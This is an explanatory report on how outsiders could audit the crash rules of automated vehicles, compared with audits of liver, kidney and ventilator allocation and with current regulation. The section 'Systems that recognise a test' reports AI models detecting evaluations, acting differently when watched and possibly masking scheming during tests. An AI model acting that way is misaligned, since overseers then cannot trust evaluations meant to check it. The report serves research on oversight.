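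If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed choice proves that age made a difference. If its output varies, the auditor has to run many pairs. Suppose the choice changes in 20 of 200 pairs, and in 15 of those the vehicle endangers the person only when they are old. If age had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and 15 or more of the 20 would go against the older person only about 2% of the time.

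A paired test can easily miss a bias if one manoeuvre scores far better than the others. Suppose the maker secretly counts an old pedestrian's risk at 90% of its real value. If both pedestrians in the three-manoeuvre case are old, Stay's total rises from -5.25 to -4.73. Wall still has the best total, -4.60, so the vehicle makes the same choice whatever the pedestrians' ages and appears unbiased. But if the passenger's risk is 0.65 instead of 0.60, Wall's total is -4.93. The vehicle then hits the wall to avoid young pedestrians but stays in its lane if they are old. The auditor should therefore repeat each pair at many levels of risk.

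It is also hard to test the effect of age alone, because an old person is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact. If the risk software takes this into account, a vehicle that minimises expected deaths may treat the two differently even though it gives their lives equal weight. The auditor can't decide whether this is a failure until someone settles whether the ban covers all uses of age or only unequal weights.

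An auditor can learn more by running the test at two points in the software. Giving the planner a list of people with their risks and ages tests the crash rule alone, and giving the whole system camera images tests its perception as well. A vehicle could pass with the list and fail with the images, for example because it recognises children later than adults. Testing the planner separately requires more access, since the maker has to open a connection inside the software.

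### Proving that the code follows the rule

Unlike tests, which cover a sample of what a system might do, formal verification covers everything it might do, but only within a mathematical description of the system. In model checking, the most popular technique, a program explores every possible run of the software and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. The auditor needs the code or an exact model of it, which is much more than most makers give outsiders.

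*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies this to a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each of a robot's possible actions and keeps only those with the least bad results for people. The paper places a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot can get in the way.

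One verification study proved that a robot always reached its destination. It couldn't prove that nobody fell into a hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person in danger. It did prove that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person didn't fall in.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine by itself, using every possible mix of four outcomes for each of four actions (65,536 combinations). They proved, with a certainty that ordinary testing can't give, that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole unless it predicts the same for every other action.

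However, the proof depends on the engine's predictions, and a simplified world can be misleading. On the grid, one person never fell in and the other did with a probability of about 0.72, so the robot saved both about 28% of the time. In an earlier experiment with small physical robots, some of them standing in for people, the rescuer saved both in only 9% of runs and at least one in about 58%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot could reach any square in one step.

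A proof about a pilotless aircraft has the same limitation. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave a software agent a ranked list of ethical principles and proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". In one scenario, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and its options can include an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers checked its decision for every combination of these options, including that it lands on the road only if no empty field is available. But if its cameras miss the people in a field, it can land on them without contradicting the proof. Fisher said in a workshop talk that this kind of verification covers what a system tries to do and why, not what it does.

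Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish proving that software follows its ethical rules from checking that they are the right rules. For example, they programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and lighting a value of -1, because it uses electricity. When a fire broke out at night, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. This made the lighting a bad effect used as a means to a good one, so the program ruled out evacuating anyone.

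Each part of that specification looks reasonable, and a future resident might well have approved it. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking a system against scenarios with an obvious answer, such as a fire, in which the house should always evacuate.

The same approach would find a flaw in the specification for the three-manoeuvre case. The specification can select a path even when another is at least as good on all three theories and better on one, which seems obviously wrong. Suppose there are two slightly different paths into the wall, with risks to the passenger of 0.600 and 0.605. Their totals, -4.60 and about -4.63, are within 0.05 of each other, so the specification treats them as tied and selects whichever path needs less steering, even if it is the more dangerous one. An attempt to prove that this never happens would fail and produce this example, and the maker could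 then decide whether to accept it or change the rule for ties.

Proofs are much harder to extend to perception. To prove that a camera system always recognises pedestrians, somebody would first have to define mathematically what counts as an image of a pedestrian, and nobody can do that precisely. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that this kind of verification requires a symbolic representation of what a learned component has learned. They think it is unrealistic to prove a whole complex system correct, but that proofs can provide evidence about its core parts.

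*Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Priya and Rao, who used automated theorem proving to check ethical requirements on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. For an automated vehicle, though, an auditor could usually prove only that the planner selects Wall if the risks are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The auditor would need other evidence that those risks are accurate.

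### Reconstructing a crash

After a real crash, an investigator needs the vehicle's records and preferably a working copy of its software. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data, such as the car's speed and whether the driver was braking. From this, the investigator could establish that the vehicle turned into the wall at a certain speed, but not whether its software had evaluated staying in the lane or how much risk it had estimated for that option.

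In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would record, among other data, the internal states of the part of a robot that makes ethical decisions. Charisi and colleagues, who include Winfield, want driverless cars to have one with a common industry standard, as aircraft have flight recorders. They note that researchers still have to work out which data it should record, how often and over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

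For the three-manoeuvre case, the box would need to keep the list of paths, everyone's estimated risk on each one, the totals, the software version and the exact time of each calculation. The investigator could then replay the crash by giving the same version the same inputs. If the software selects Stay in the replay, either the record is incomplete or something other than the recorded inputs affected the decision. Software often depends on random numbers or on which calculation finishes first, so the box also has to record those numbers and the order in which calculations finish.

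The investigator could also change the inputs, for instance by raising the passenger's risk to 0.75 and checking that the vehicle now stays in its lane. Charisi and colleagues suggest letting investigators and lawyers watch a robot's internal simulation of the moments before an accident, including the alternatives it had.

A replay alone shows what the software calculated from its inputs, not whether those inputs were correct. If the software missed one pedestrian hidden behind the other, the replay will repeat the mistake. The investigator has to compare the record with independent evidence, such as witnesses, other cameras and marks on the road. The estimated probabilities are harder to check. The passenger's death doesn't show that 0.6 was the wrong risk. An investigator would need records of many crashes to find out whether people with an estimated risk of 0.6 die about 60% of the time.

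Records are also less useful when the decision comes from a large neural network. Charisi and colleagues point out that such a system may weigh a million features, while a person can only follow an explanation that mentions a few. Any readable explanation therefore simplifies the decision and may be wrong about which features mattered.

### Checking a secret rule

Makers may want to keep their software secret from competitors. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues explained how outsiders could still check that an organisation applies a fixed rule.

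The organisation first makes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its rule without revealing it. A car maker, for example, would combine the file containing its rule with a long random number and run both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It would publish the string before selling the car. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the maker can't find a different rule that gives the same string. If it later has to reveal the file and the number in court, anyone can rerun the hash and see whether it changed the rule after the crash.

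The random number is there to prevent guessing. Without it, the only secret would be how 100 percentage points are divided among three theories. There are 5,151 possibilities, and a competitor could try them all in less than a second.

The maker could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the rule the maker committed to, applied to the risks in the crash record, gives Wall. The maker's computer turns this calculation into a large set of equations and proves that it knows secret values that satisfy them all. The auditor needs the commitment, the record and the proof to check the result, but doesn't need to see the rule.

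These proofs used to be practical only for small calculations, but they have improved quickly. zkLLM (Sun et al., 2024) can prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters produced a given output. FairProof (Yadav et al., 2024) gives people a certificate of how fairly a secret neural network treated them compared with similar people, though it only works for small networks. MEC needs just a few multiplications for each path, so the crash rule's calculations would be easy to prove. Proving the perception software's calculations would take much longer, but an investigator wouldn't need the proof immediately.

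Cryptography can't show that the rule is good or that the recorded risks were accurate. The proof also applies only to a file, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the car was running that file, such as a signed report from a secure chip in the car.

It isn't clear that a crash rule should be secret. Its credences and scales have little commercial value compared with the perception software, and people on the road have a strong interest in knowing them. Zero-knowledge proofs seem better suited to the rest of the system.

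### The same behaviour from different moral judgements

Suppose an auditor can run as many tests as they like, and the vehicle follows MEC perfectly. The auditor still can't discover the maker's credences from its behaviour. Let sᵢ be the scale of theory i, meaning how much one of its points is worth in a common unit. The total for option A is then

p₁s₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂s₂ × CW₂(A) + p₃s₃ × CW₃(A).

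The rule uses each credence only multiplied by its scale, so two makers with the same three products will always make the same choices. Multiplying all three products by the same positive number doesn't change the choices either, because the options stay in the same order.

Maker A has the usual credences but thinks Theory 2's scores should count triple. Maker B counts every theory's scores equally but has different credences. B's credence in each theory is A's credence times the weight A gives that theory's scores, divided by the sum of these products, 1.70.

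| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in Theories 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.235, 0.618, 0.147 |
| Scales | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Products | 0.40, 1.05, 0.25 | 0.235, 0.618, 0.147 |
| Total for Stay | -5.25 | -3.09 |
| Total for Pavement | -15.70 | -9.24 |
| Total for Wall | -6.00 | -3.53 |

All of A's totals are 1.70 times B's, so both vehicles stay in their lane. They will also make the same choice in every other crash, provided A's margin for ties is also 1.70 times B's. Yet A assigns Theory 2 a probability below 50%, while B assigns it one above 50%.

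Even with perfect tests, an auditor can learn only two numbers, the ratios between the three products, although the maker had to choose two credences and two exchange rates. Economists face a similar problem with insurance, because someone who pays a lot to insure a house against floods may think a flood is likely, or may think losing the house would be especially terrible.

New arguments about ethics may not reveal the difference. If an argument leads both makers to double the odds of Theory 2 against each of the other theories, Theory 2's product doubles relative to the others for both makers, and the vehicles still make the same choices.

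The auditor can't even tell whether the maker was uncertain. Maker C might be sure of a single theory that gives a weight of 0.40 to expected deaths, 1.05 to moving danger onto people and 0.25 to the highest individual risk. C's vehicle would behave exactly like A's.

This makes some regulations unenforceable by testing. Suppose a ministry required credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 but let makers choose the scales. A maker that wanted to almost ignore Theory 2 could adopt the official credence and give the theory a scale of 0.01. The ministry would have to fix the scales too, or fix only the product of each theory's credence and scale, which an auditor can check. It could fix the scales by requiring makers to equalise the theories' variances over a published set of options. Tests could then reveal the credences, although their values would depend on which options were in the set.

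Other decision rules hide the credences in different ways. Under My Favourite Theory, for instance, tests could show which theory has the most credence, but not whether that credence is 40% or 90%.

An auditor needs documents as well as tests to find out which moral judgement the maker made. Even the source code might not be enough, because an engineer could have multiplied 0.35 by 3 and stored only 1.05. The maker would have to record the two numbers separately, with its reasons for each, before anyone had a motive to change them.

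### Systems that recognise a test

Auditors who rely on tests assume that a system behaves the same way in ordinary use. Volkswagen violated this assumption for several years until 2015 by selling diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars fully controlled their emissions only during these tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover this by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

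Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device deliberately, so someone with the source code could have found it. An AI system may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

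There is evidence that some models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to withhold or distort information. After the training, the rate of such behaviour in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a further experiment in which the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The bad behaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added them. So part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

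Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) covers a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings, then compared the results with behaviour in roughly similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The purpose a model attributed to the test seemed to matter most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they misidentified it as resisting malicious instructions. An auditor therefore can't correct for test recognition just by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse.

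Test recognition also weakens the 3/n bound. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves as it would in real use only when it doesn't suspect a test, and that it suspects one 96% of the time. Out of 30,000 tests without a failure, only 1,200 would be informative, so the bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. The auditor may not know how often the model suspects a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

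These findings concern language models, so they apply more directly to vehicles that use one to help them drive. A planner that only compares numerical risks has no representation of an audit, though its maker could still add a defeat device. A learned planner might react to differences between simulated and real images.

The West Virginia researchers' method of comparing tests with ordinary use is hard to apply to unavoidable crashes because they are so rare in ordinary use. An auditor could add a pedestrian or a brake failure to recordings of real journeys. But OpenAI found that models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated responses contain inconsistencies, and a driving system could recognise an altered recording in the same way.

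## What have audits of organ and intensive-care rules found?

Hospitals already use written rules for choices where harm can't be avoided, such as who gets a donated liver or the last free ventilator. Outside researchers have tested some of these rules on the records of thousands of patients, which nobody can yet do for a crash rule.

### How Britain ranks liver patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before then, livers went to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients by need. Now most livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria go to a named patient on a national list, after more urgent groups have been considered. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to hospitals, which choose the recipients.

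NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains how the ranking works. Each patient gets a transplant benefit score for the particular liver on offer:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

The software estimates both from 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor. It counts only the first five years, so neither figure can exceed about 1,826 days. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to accept. Scores have five decimal places, and an exact tie goes to the patient with the lower registration number.

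Some patients have conditions that put them on a separate list, ordered by waiting time. A random draw sends 10% of livers to that list, so the scheme includes a lottery between groups. Anyone with the records can check this proportion. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 4,910 livers went through the draw and 491 went to the separate list.

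### Why younger patients scored badly

In 2024, Attia and colleagues modelled the score using records from the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data. They had complete data for 1,808 patients who were ill enough to join the waiting list. The table gives the median for each age group.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
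| Predicted days of survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days of survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill as measured by UKELD, an earlier British score based on blood tests, but the older group's allocation score was almost twice as high. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60 to have a good chance of an offer, while some older patients could expect one with a UKELD score below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

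The five-year limit explains much of this. Suppose a younger patient would live 30 years with a transplant and 861 days without one, while an older patient would live 15 years with a transplant and 263 days without one. The transplant gives the younger patient about 27.6 extra years and the older one about 14.3. But the formula ignores everything after year five, so both get nearly the same credit for survival after the operation, and the younger patient loses points for being likely to live longer without a transplant.

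Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that the five-year limit also defeats the purpose of the score. Predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years for most groups, so it hardly affects the ranking. The score mostly measures how soon someone will die without a transplant, although its designers meant it to measure benefit as well as need. The designers chose five years because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. A patient group had warned them in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would underestimate what younger people stood to gain.

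Extending the limit might not help younger patients as much as they hope. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had a transplant with those who didn't, over a longer period. The survival gain was 4.93 years for people aged 18–29, 6.43 for those aged 30–49, 6.30 for those aged 50–69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. These figures also count survival only up to a fixed time limit, so they may still understate the gain for the youngest. But they suggest a longer limit would remove most of the advantage of patients in their fifties and sixties without putting the young far ahead.

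### Living longer with cancer

In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues reported that the formula predicted patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score.

The formula's designers fitted one model to patients with cancer and another to patients without. Each model seemed reasonable by itself, and no single number in the formula looked wrong. Researchers found the error only when they ran similar patients through both models, much as an auditor would in a paired test of a vehicle.

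The health service had found the problem too. In 2021 its statisticians tried 14 versions of the formula on 1,194 patient registrations and 559 donors from 2018–19. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the results, including these:

| | Deaths or removals for worsening illness | Livers offered first to a cancer patient | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing formula | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
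| Recommended formula | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, so the statisticians ruled out versions that gave them fewer than 10% of first offers. Those versions included the ones with the most expected patient-years. With the formula they recommended, the statisticians gave up 200 expected patient-years, or about 5%, for a more even distribution. The loss may not be real, since the estimate depends on one survival model. But if it is, the statisticians made a moral trade-off in what looked like a technical update. They also acknowledged that the new formula would give more livers to older patients. In the simulation, people aged 17–49 received 131 livers, compared with the 156 they actually received.

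A low share of livers for cancer patients is a reason to investigate a formula meant to maximise benefit, but doesn't prove it faulty. *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* found that cancer patients die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without cancer, so the British prediction was wrong. But it also found that most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant, because cancer patients usually have better liver function.

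The statisticians also found that the vast majority of patients had received a transplant, died or left the list within two years of joining it. Too few deaths occurred after that to estimate five-year survival without a transplant, which is half of the score. The statisticians recommended building that part of the formula from published studies instead.

### How the health service responded

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022, before the letter in *The Lancet* appeared. The update addressed the cancer problem but kept the five-year limit. Public pressure grew in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. Meredith had discovered the score by accident, and officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She learned how age affected it from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who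 had worked with Attia.

The scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, defended its results in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). They found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplants was no worse. Later figures are less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6% to 12% in the years since. Even the early improvement may be partly due to the simultaneous change from regional to national lists.

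A committee reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with the bile-duct disease PSC, describes the draft recommendations, which included no longer using age as an unadjusted factor, considering quality of life, letting patients appeal and providing a score calculator. The charity also complained that changes the service had already agreed to were still outstanding after more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had criticised the score as a co-author of Attia's *Lancet* letter.

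### Correcting a kidney formula

An American rule for kidney transplants was much easier to correct. Adults start to build up waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until recently, many used formulas that raised the result for Black patients, by 15.9% in a common version from 2009. A patient of another race with a result of 18 therefore started to build up waiting time, but a Black patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex got a result of 20.9 and did not.

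The national transplant network banned race-adjusted estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to look for Black patients on their lists whose waiting time should have started earlier. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 people had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

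The adjustment was a single number in a published formula, so hospitals could use old blood tests to identify the patients it had delayed. They could then recalculate each person's waiting time without predicting how long anyone would live. The correction came too late for people who had already died, and it also moved other patients down the list.

### Who gets the ventilator?

Intensive-care protocols usually rank patients by how likely they are to survive. Many use the SOFA score, which gives each of six systems 0 to 4 points based on how badly it is failing: the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Under New York's 2015 guidelines for a ventilator shortage, doctors first exclude patients who are very likely to die soon even with treatment. Among the rest, patients with 7 points or fewer generally come first, followed by those with 8 to 11 and then those with more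 than 11. If patients in the same group need the same ventilator, the guidelines call for a random choice. Doctors reassess everyone after 48 and 120 hours and may move a ventilator from a patient who isn't improving to someone else.

The cut-off of 11 had some support. In a 2001 study of 352 intensive-care patients, Ferreira and colleagues found that more than 80% of those who started with a score above 11 died. But most patients who need a ventilator score lower than that, and the protocol has to rank them too. Raschke and colleagues tested the score in 2021 on 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. Across all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the one who died had the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Age alone gave 66%, so it would have predicted deaths better than the score, but many people consider using age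 discriminatory.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied about 113,000 patients at 27 American hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. They calculated that a protocol based on SOFA would have wrongly denied 9.4% of all Black patients the highest priority.

Researchers could detect these mistakes because the hospitals had treated the patients without using the protocol. If a hospital refuses someone a ventilator because of a high score and the patient dies, the death seems to confirm the prediction, even if the patient would have survived with treatment. The best time to audit such a rule is therefore before anyone uses it.

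In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered parliament to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short. The resulting 2022 law let doctors choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival, and ruled out age, disability and frailty as criteria. It also banned withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another, which the New York guidelines allow. Intensive-care and emergency doctors challenged the law, and the court declared its triage rules void in a decision published in November 2025. It held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them, because its authority over infectious disease covers fighting a disease but not managing the consequences for hospitals. The court didn't decide whether short-term survival is the right criterion, so the German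 states now have to consider that question.

### Checking the formula and questioning its aim

The liver and kidney audits depended on a formula that outsiders could run and records to run it on. The UK registry also covers patients who don't get a liver, so researchers can find out what happened to them. Hospitals must send regular updates on every patient, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* describes how the service checks that they do. A standing committee, the Liver Advisory Group, oversees the scheme and can change it. The registry doesn't cover people whose doctors never put them on the list. The Health Research Authority's *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK (EquiLT-UK) v1* describes a study that will link hospital and death records to the registry to look for unfairness at that earlier stage.

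This evidence can't show whether a formula has the right aim. Britain's score is meant to maximise years of life, while American liver allocation gives priority to whoever is likely to die soonest. Theories 1 and 3 differ similarly, since one adds up benefits and the other focuses on the person in most danger. Attia and colleagues warned that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data might make the British score's predictions of benefit inaccurate. Better data could correct the predictions, but couldn't show that a health service should maximise years of life. Narayanan and colleagues think a health service should adopt that aim only after a democratic process. The 2025 review may change the aim, since the charity's response refers to a "needs-based" score.

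### Why vehicles are harder to audit

British hospitals carried out 7,640 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2017 and September 2025, or about 900 a year, and each followed a choice about who should get the organ. Unavoidable crashes that involve a real choice between victims are so rare that one carmaker might not see enough of them in decades to test its rule. Carmakers would have to pool their records, as hospitals do.

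Hospitals also have more time than vehicles do. A transplant team can repeat a blood test and has 45 minutes to reject an offer that makes no sense. A vehicle must decide in a fraction of a second, and nobody can overrule it. It records its software's estimates of where people were and how likely they were to die, but the scene they describe is gone by the time an investigator arrives.

Outcomes are also harder to compare for vehicles. A liver patient who misses one offer stays on the list, and researchers can see how long she survives. If a vehicle hits the wall instead of the pedestrians, nobody finds out whether their risk of death was really 0.5. An auditor could still check the estimated risks against ordinary collisions, which are much more common. But the results might not carry over to emergencies with several people in danger, just as SOFA predicted deaths less well among patients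 who all needed ventilators.

Testing a crash rule in simulation avoids some of these problems, but the results may hold only until the next software update. In September 2019 an update to Britain's kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed how many patients the liver scheme named for offers, and removing the fault took eight days. Vehicle software changes far more often than a transplant policy, and a similar fault in a crash rule could go unnoticed until somebody died.

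## What do regulators require, and who checks?

As of late 2026, neither the United Nations vehicle rules nor the laws of the EU, Germany, the UK, China or the United States require a car maker to tell the public how its vehicles distribute unavoidable harm. The European rules come closest, because they ban two ways of distributing that harm and let officials check that a vehicle complies.

| | Must the maker disclose how the vehicle distributes harm? | Who examines it? | What can they see? | Is the result public? |
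|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | Not expressly | National approval authorities | Safety case, audits, tests, incident reports | Reports go to authorities |
| EU | Only to the authority, as far as the two bans require | National approval authorities | The maker's file, confidential analysis, tests, incident reports | Reports go to authorities |
| Germany | As in the EU | The Federal Motor Transport Authority | The maker's file and anything else it needs for the approval | The file stays with the authority |
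| UK (full scheme due in 2027) | Not expressly | The transport department and its inspectors | Information they formally demand | Yearly reports on overall performance |
| China | Not expressly | The industry ministry and its test bodies | Documents, tests, recorded data | Makers' files stay private |
| United States | No | Nobody before sale; the safety regulator after crashes | Crash reports, and documents it demands in an investigation | Crash reports, with some details withheld |

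### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries admit cars to the market in two ways. In the EU, an authority must approve a model before anyone may sell it (type approval). In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles. One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries with type approval. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also covers the United States and China but has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it into its own law.

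Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Under both texts, the maker must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the safety case must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Auditors also examine the maker's safety management system (its procedures for finding and fixing dangers). Tests take place on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and the maker must report incidents after the vehicles go on sale. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the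 safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The draft global text contains little on unavoidable crashes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes a requirement that the system "aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Like a duty to "minimise harm", this would let one maker choose Wall and another choose Stay. Comparing the vehicle with a careful human driver doesn't settle the choice either, because a human in that position mostly just reacts.

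An authority could still ask the maker to include its crash rule in the safety case. The guidance that UN experts are writing for makers and authorities is the natural place to recommend this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that the experts planned to refine for a session in September.

### What a European inspector can see

The EU's own rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), include the bans on weighing people by personal characteristics and on putting occupants' lives above other people's. The maker's file has to show that the vehicle meets these requirements, and the authority may test any of them. An inspector could therefore refuse approval if a paired test showed that a pedestrian's age changed the manoeuvre. The two bans are the only ethical grounds on which a vehicle can fail in Europe.

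The maker also has to explain its "control strategies", which by definition can cover what the vehicle does when a collision is imminent. It isn't clear whether the explanation must include a rule for choosing between Stay and Wall.

The authority keeps the main file for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps a more confidential analysis, which it must let inspectors examine, for instance at its engineering offices. This analysis must cover how the vehicle decides on emergency manoeuvres, so it is the document most likely to contain a crash rule, but the manufacturer never has to hand it over. Inspectors spot-check the safety argument and may easily not ask about the rule.

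None of the compulsory scenarios on the minimum list makes the vehicle choose between people, so they wouldn't prompt an assessor to ask how it would choose. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hid the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

One clause of the regulation comes close to a rule for choosing whom to protect. If a pedestrian crosses too fast for the vehicle to avoid a collision, the vehicle may switch from avoidance to reducing the severity only if the maker shows that this is safer for "the vehicle occupants and the other road users". In the three-manoeuvre case, braking in lane is safer for the passenger than hitting the wall but more dangerous for the pedestrians, and the regulation provides no method for weighing the passenger's safety against theirs.

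The regulation also suggests a safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers may use another measure instead. If a fleet encountered the three-manoeuvre case once every 100 million hours, always staying in lane would account for 10% of the permitted deaths, and always hitting the wall would account for 6%. A maker could meet the target with either rule, so an authority can learn almost nothing about which rule the vehicle follows from knowing that the target was met.

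After a crash, investigators can find out when the emergency manoeuvre began, why the system recorded it and which software version was running. But the time only has to be accurate to within a second. The system also doesn't have to store the paths it considered or the risks it estimated, and nobody can replay the decision without them.

For most uses, makers can register only 1,500 automated vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit in March, but only for automated valet parking, where vehicles drive at 30 km/h or less and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. In January the European Commission (2026) told a member of the European Parliament that it was working on removing the limit for highly automated vehicles. If it does so, the gaps in the rules will affect many more people.

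### Germany, Britain and China

Germany has its own approval procedure under a decree that took effect in July 2022. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, or KBA, grants the operating permit and monitors vehicles already on the market, according to a Bundestag document. A state authority separately approves the area where the vehicle may drive. The maker must file several items, including a description of how the vehicle works, a catalogue of test scenarios and evidence that the vehicle can handle conditions that tests can't reproduce, according to the decree's text on the legal website Verkehrslexikon. The KBA may demand anything else it needs for the approval.

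That power seems broad enough to cover a crash rule, especially since the KBA must enforce the ban on putting passengers first. But the KBA has had few chances to use it. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom complained that Germany's move from trials to regular operation had stalled.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The Act doesn't mention unavoidable harm, though ministers could include a principle about it. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

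The Act does more to give officials access to information. They can demand it from the company responsible for a vehicle, and the company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. Ministers must also publish yearly reports on how well automated vehicles meet the principles. These reports would probably show whether the vehicles crash less than human drivers, but not whom they endanger when they can't avoid a crash.

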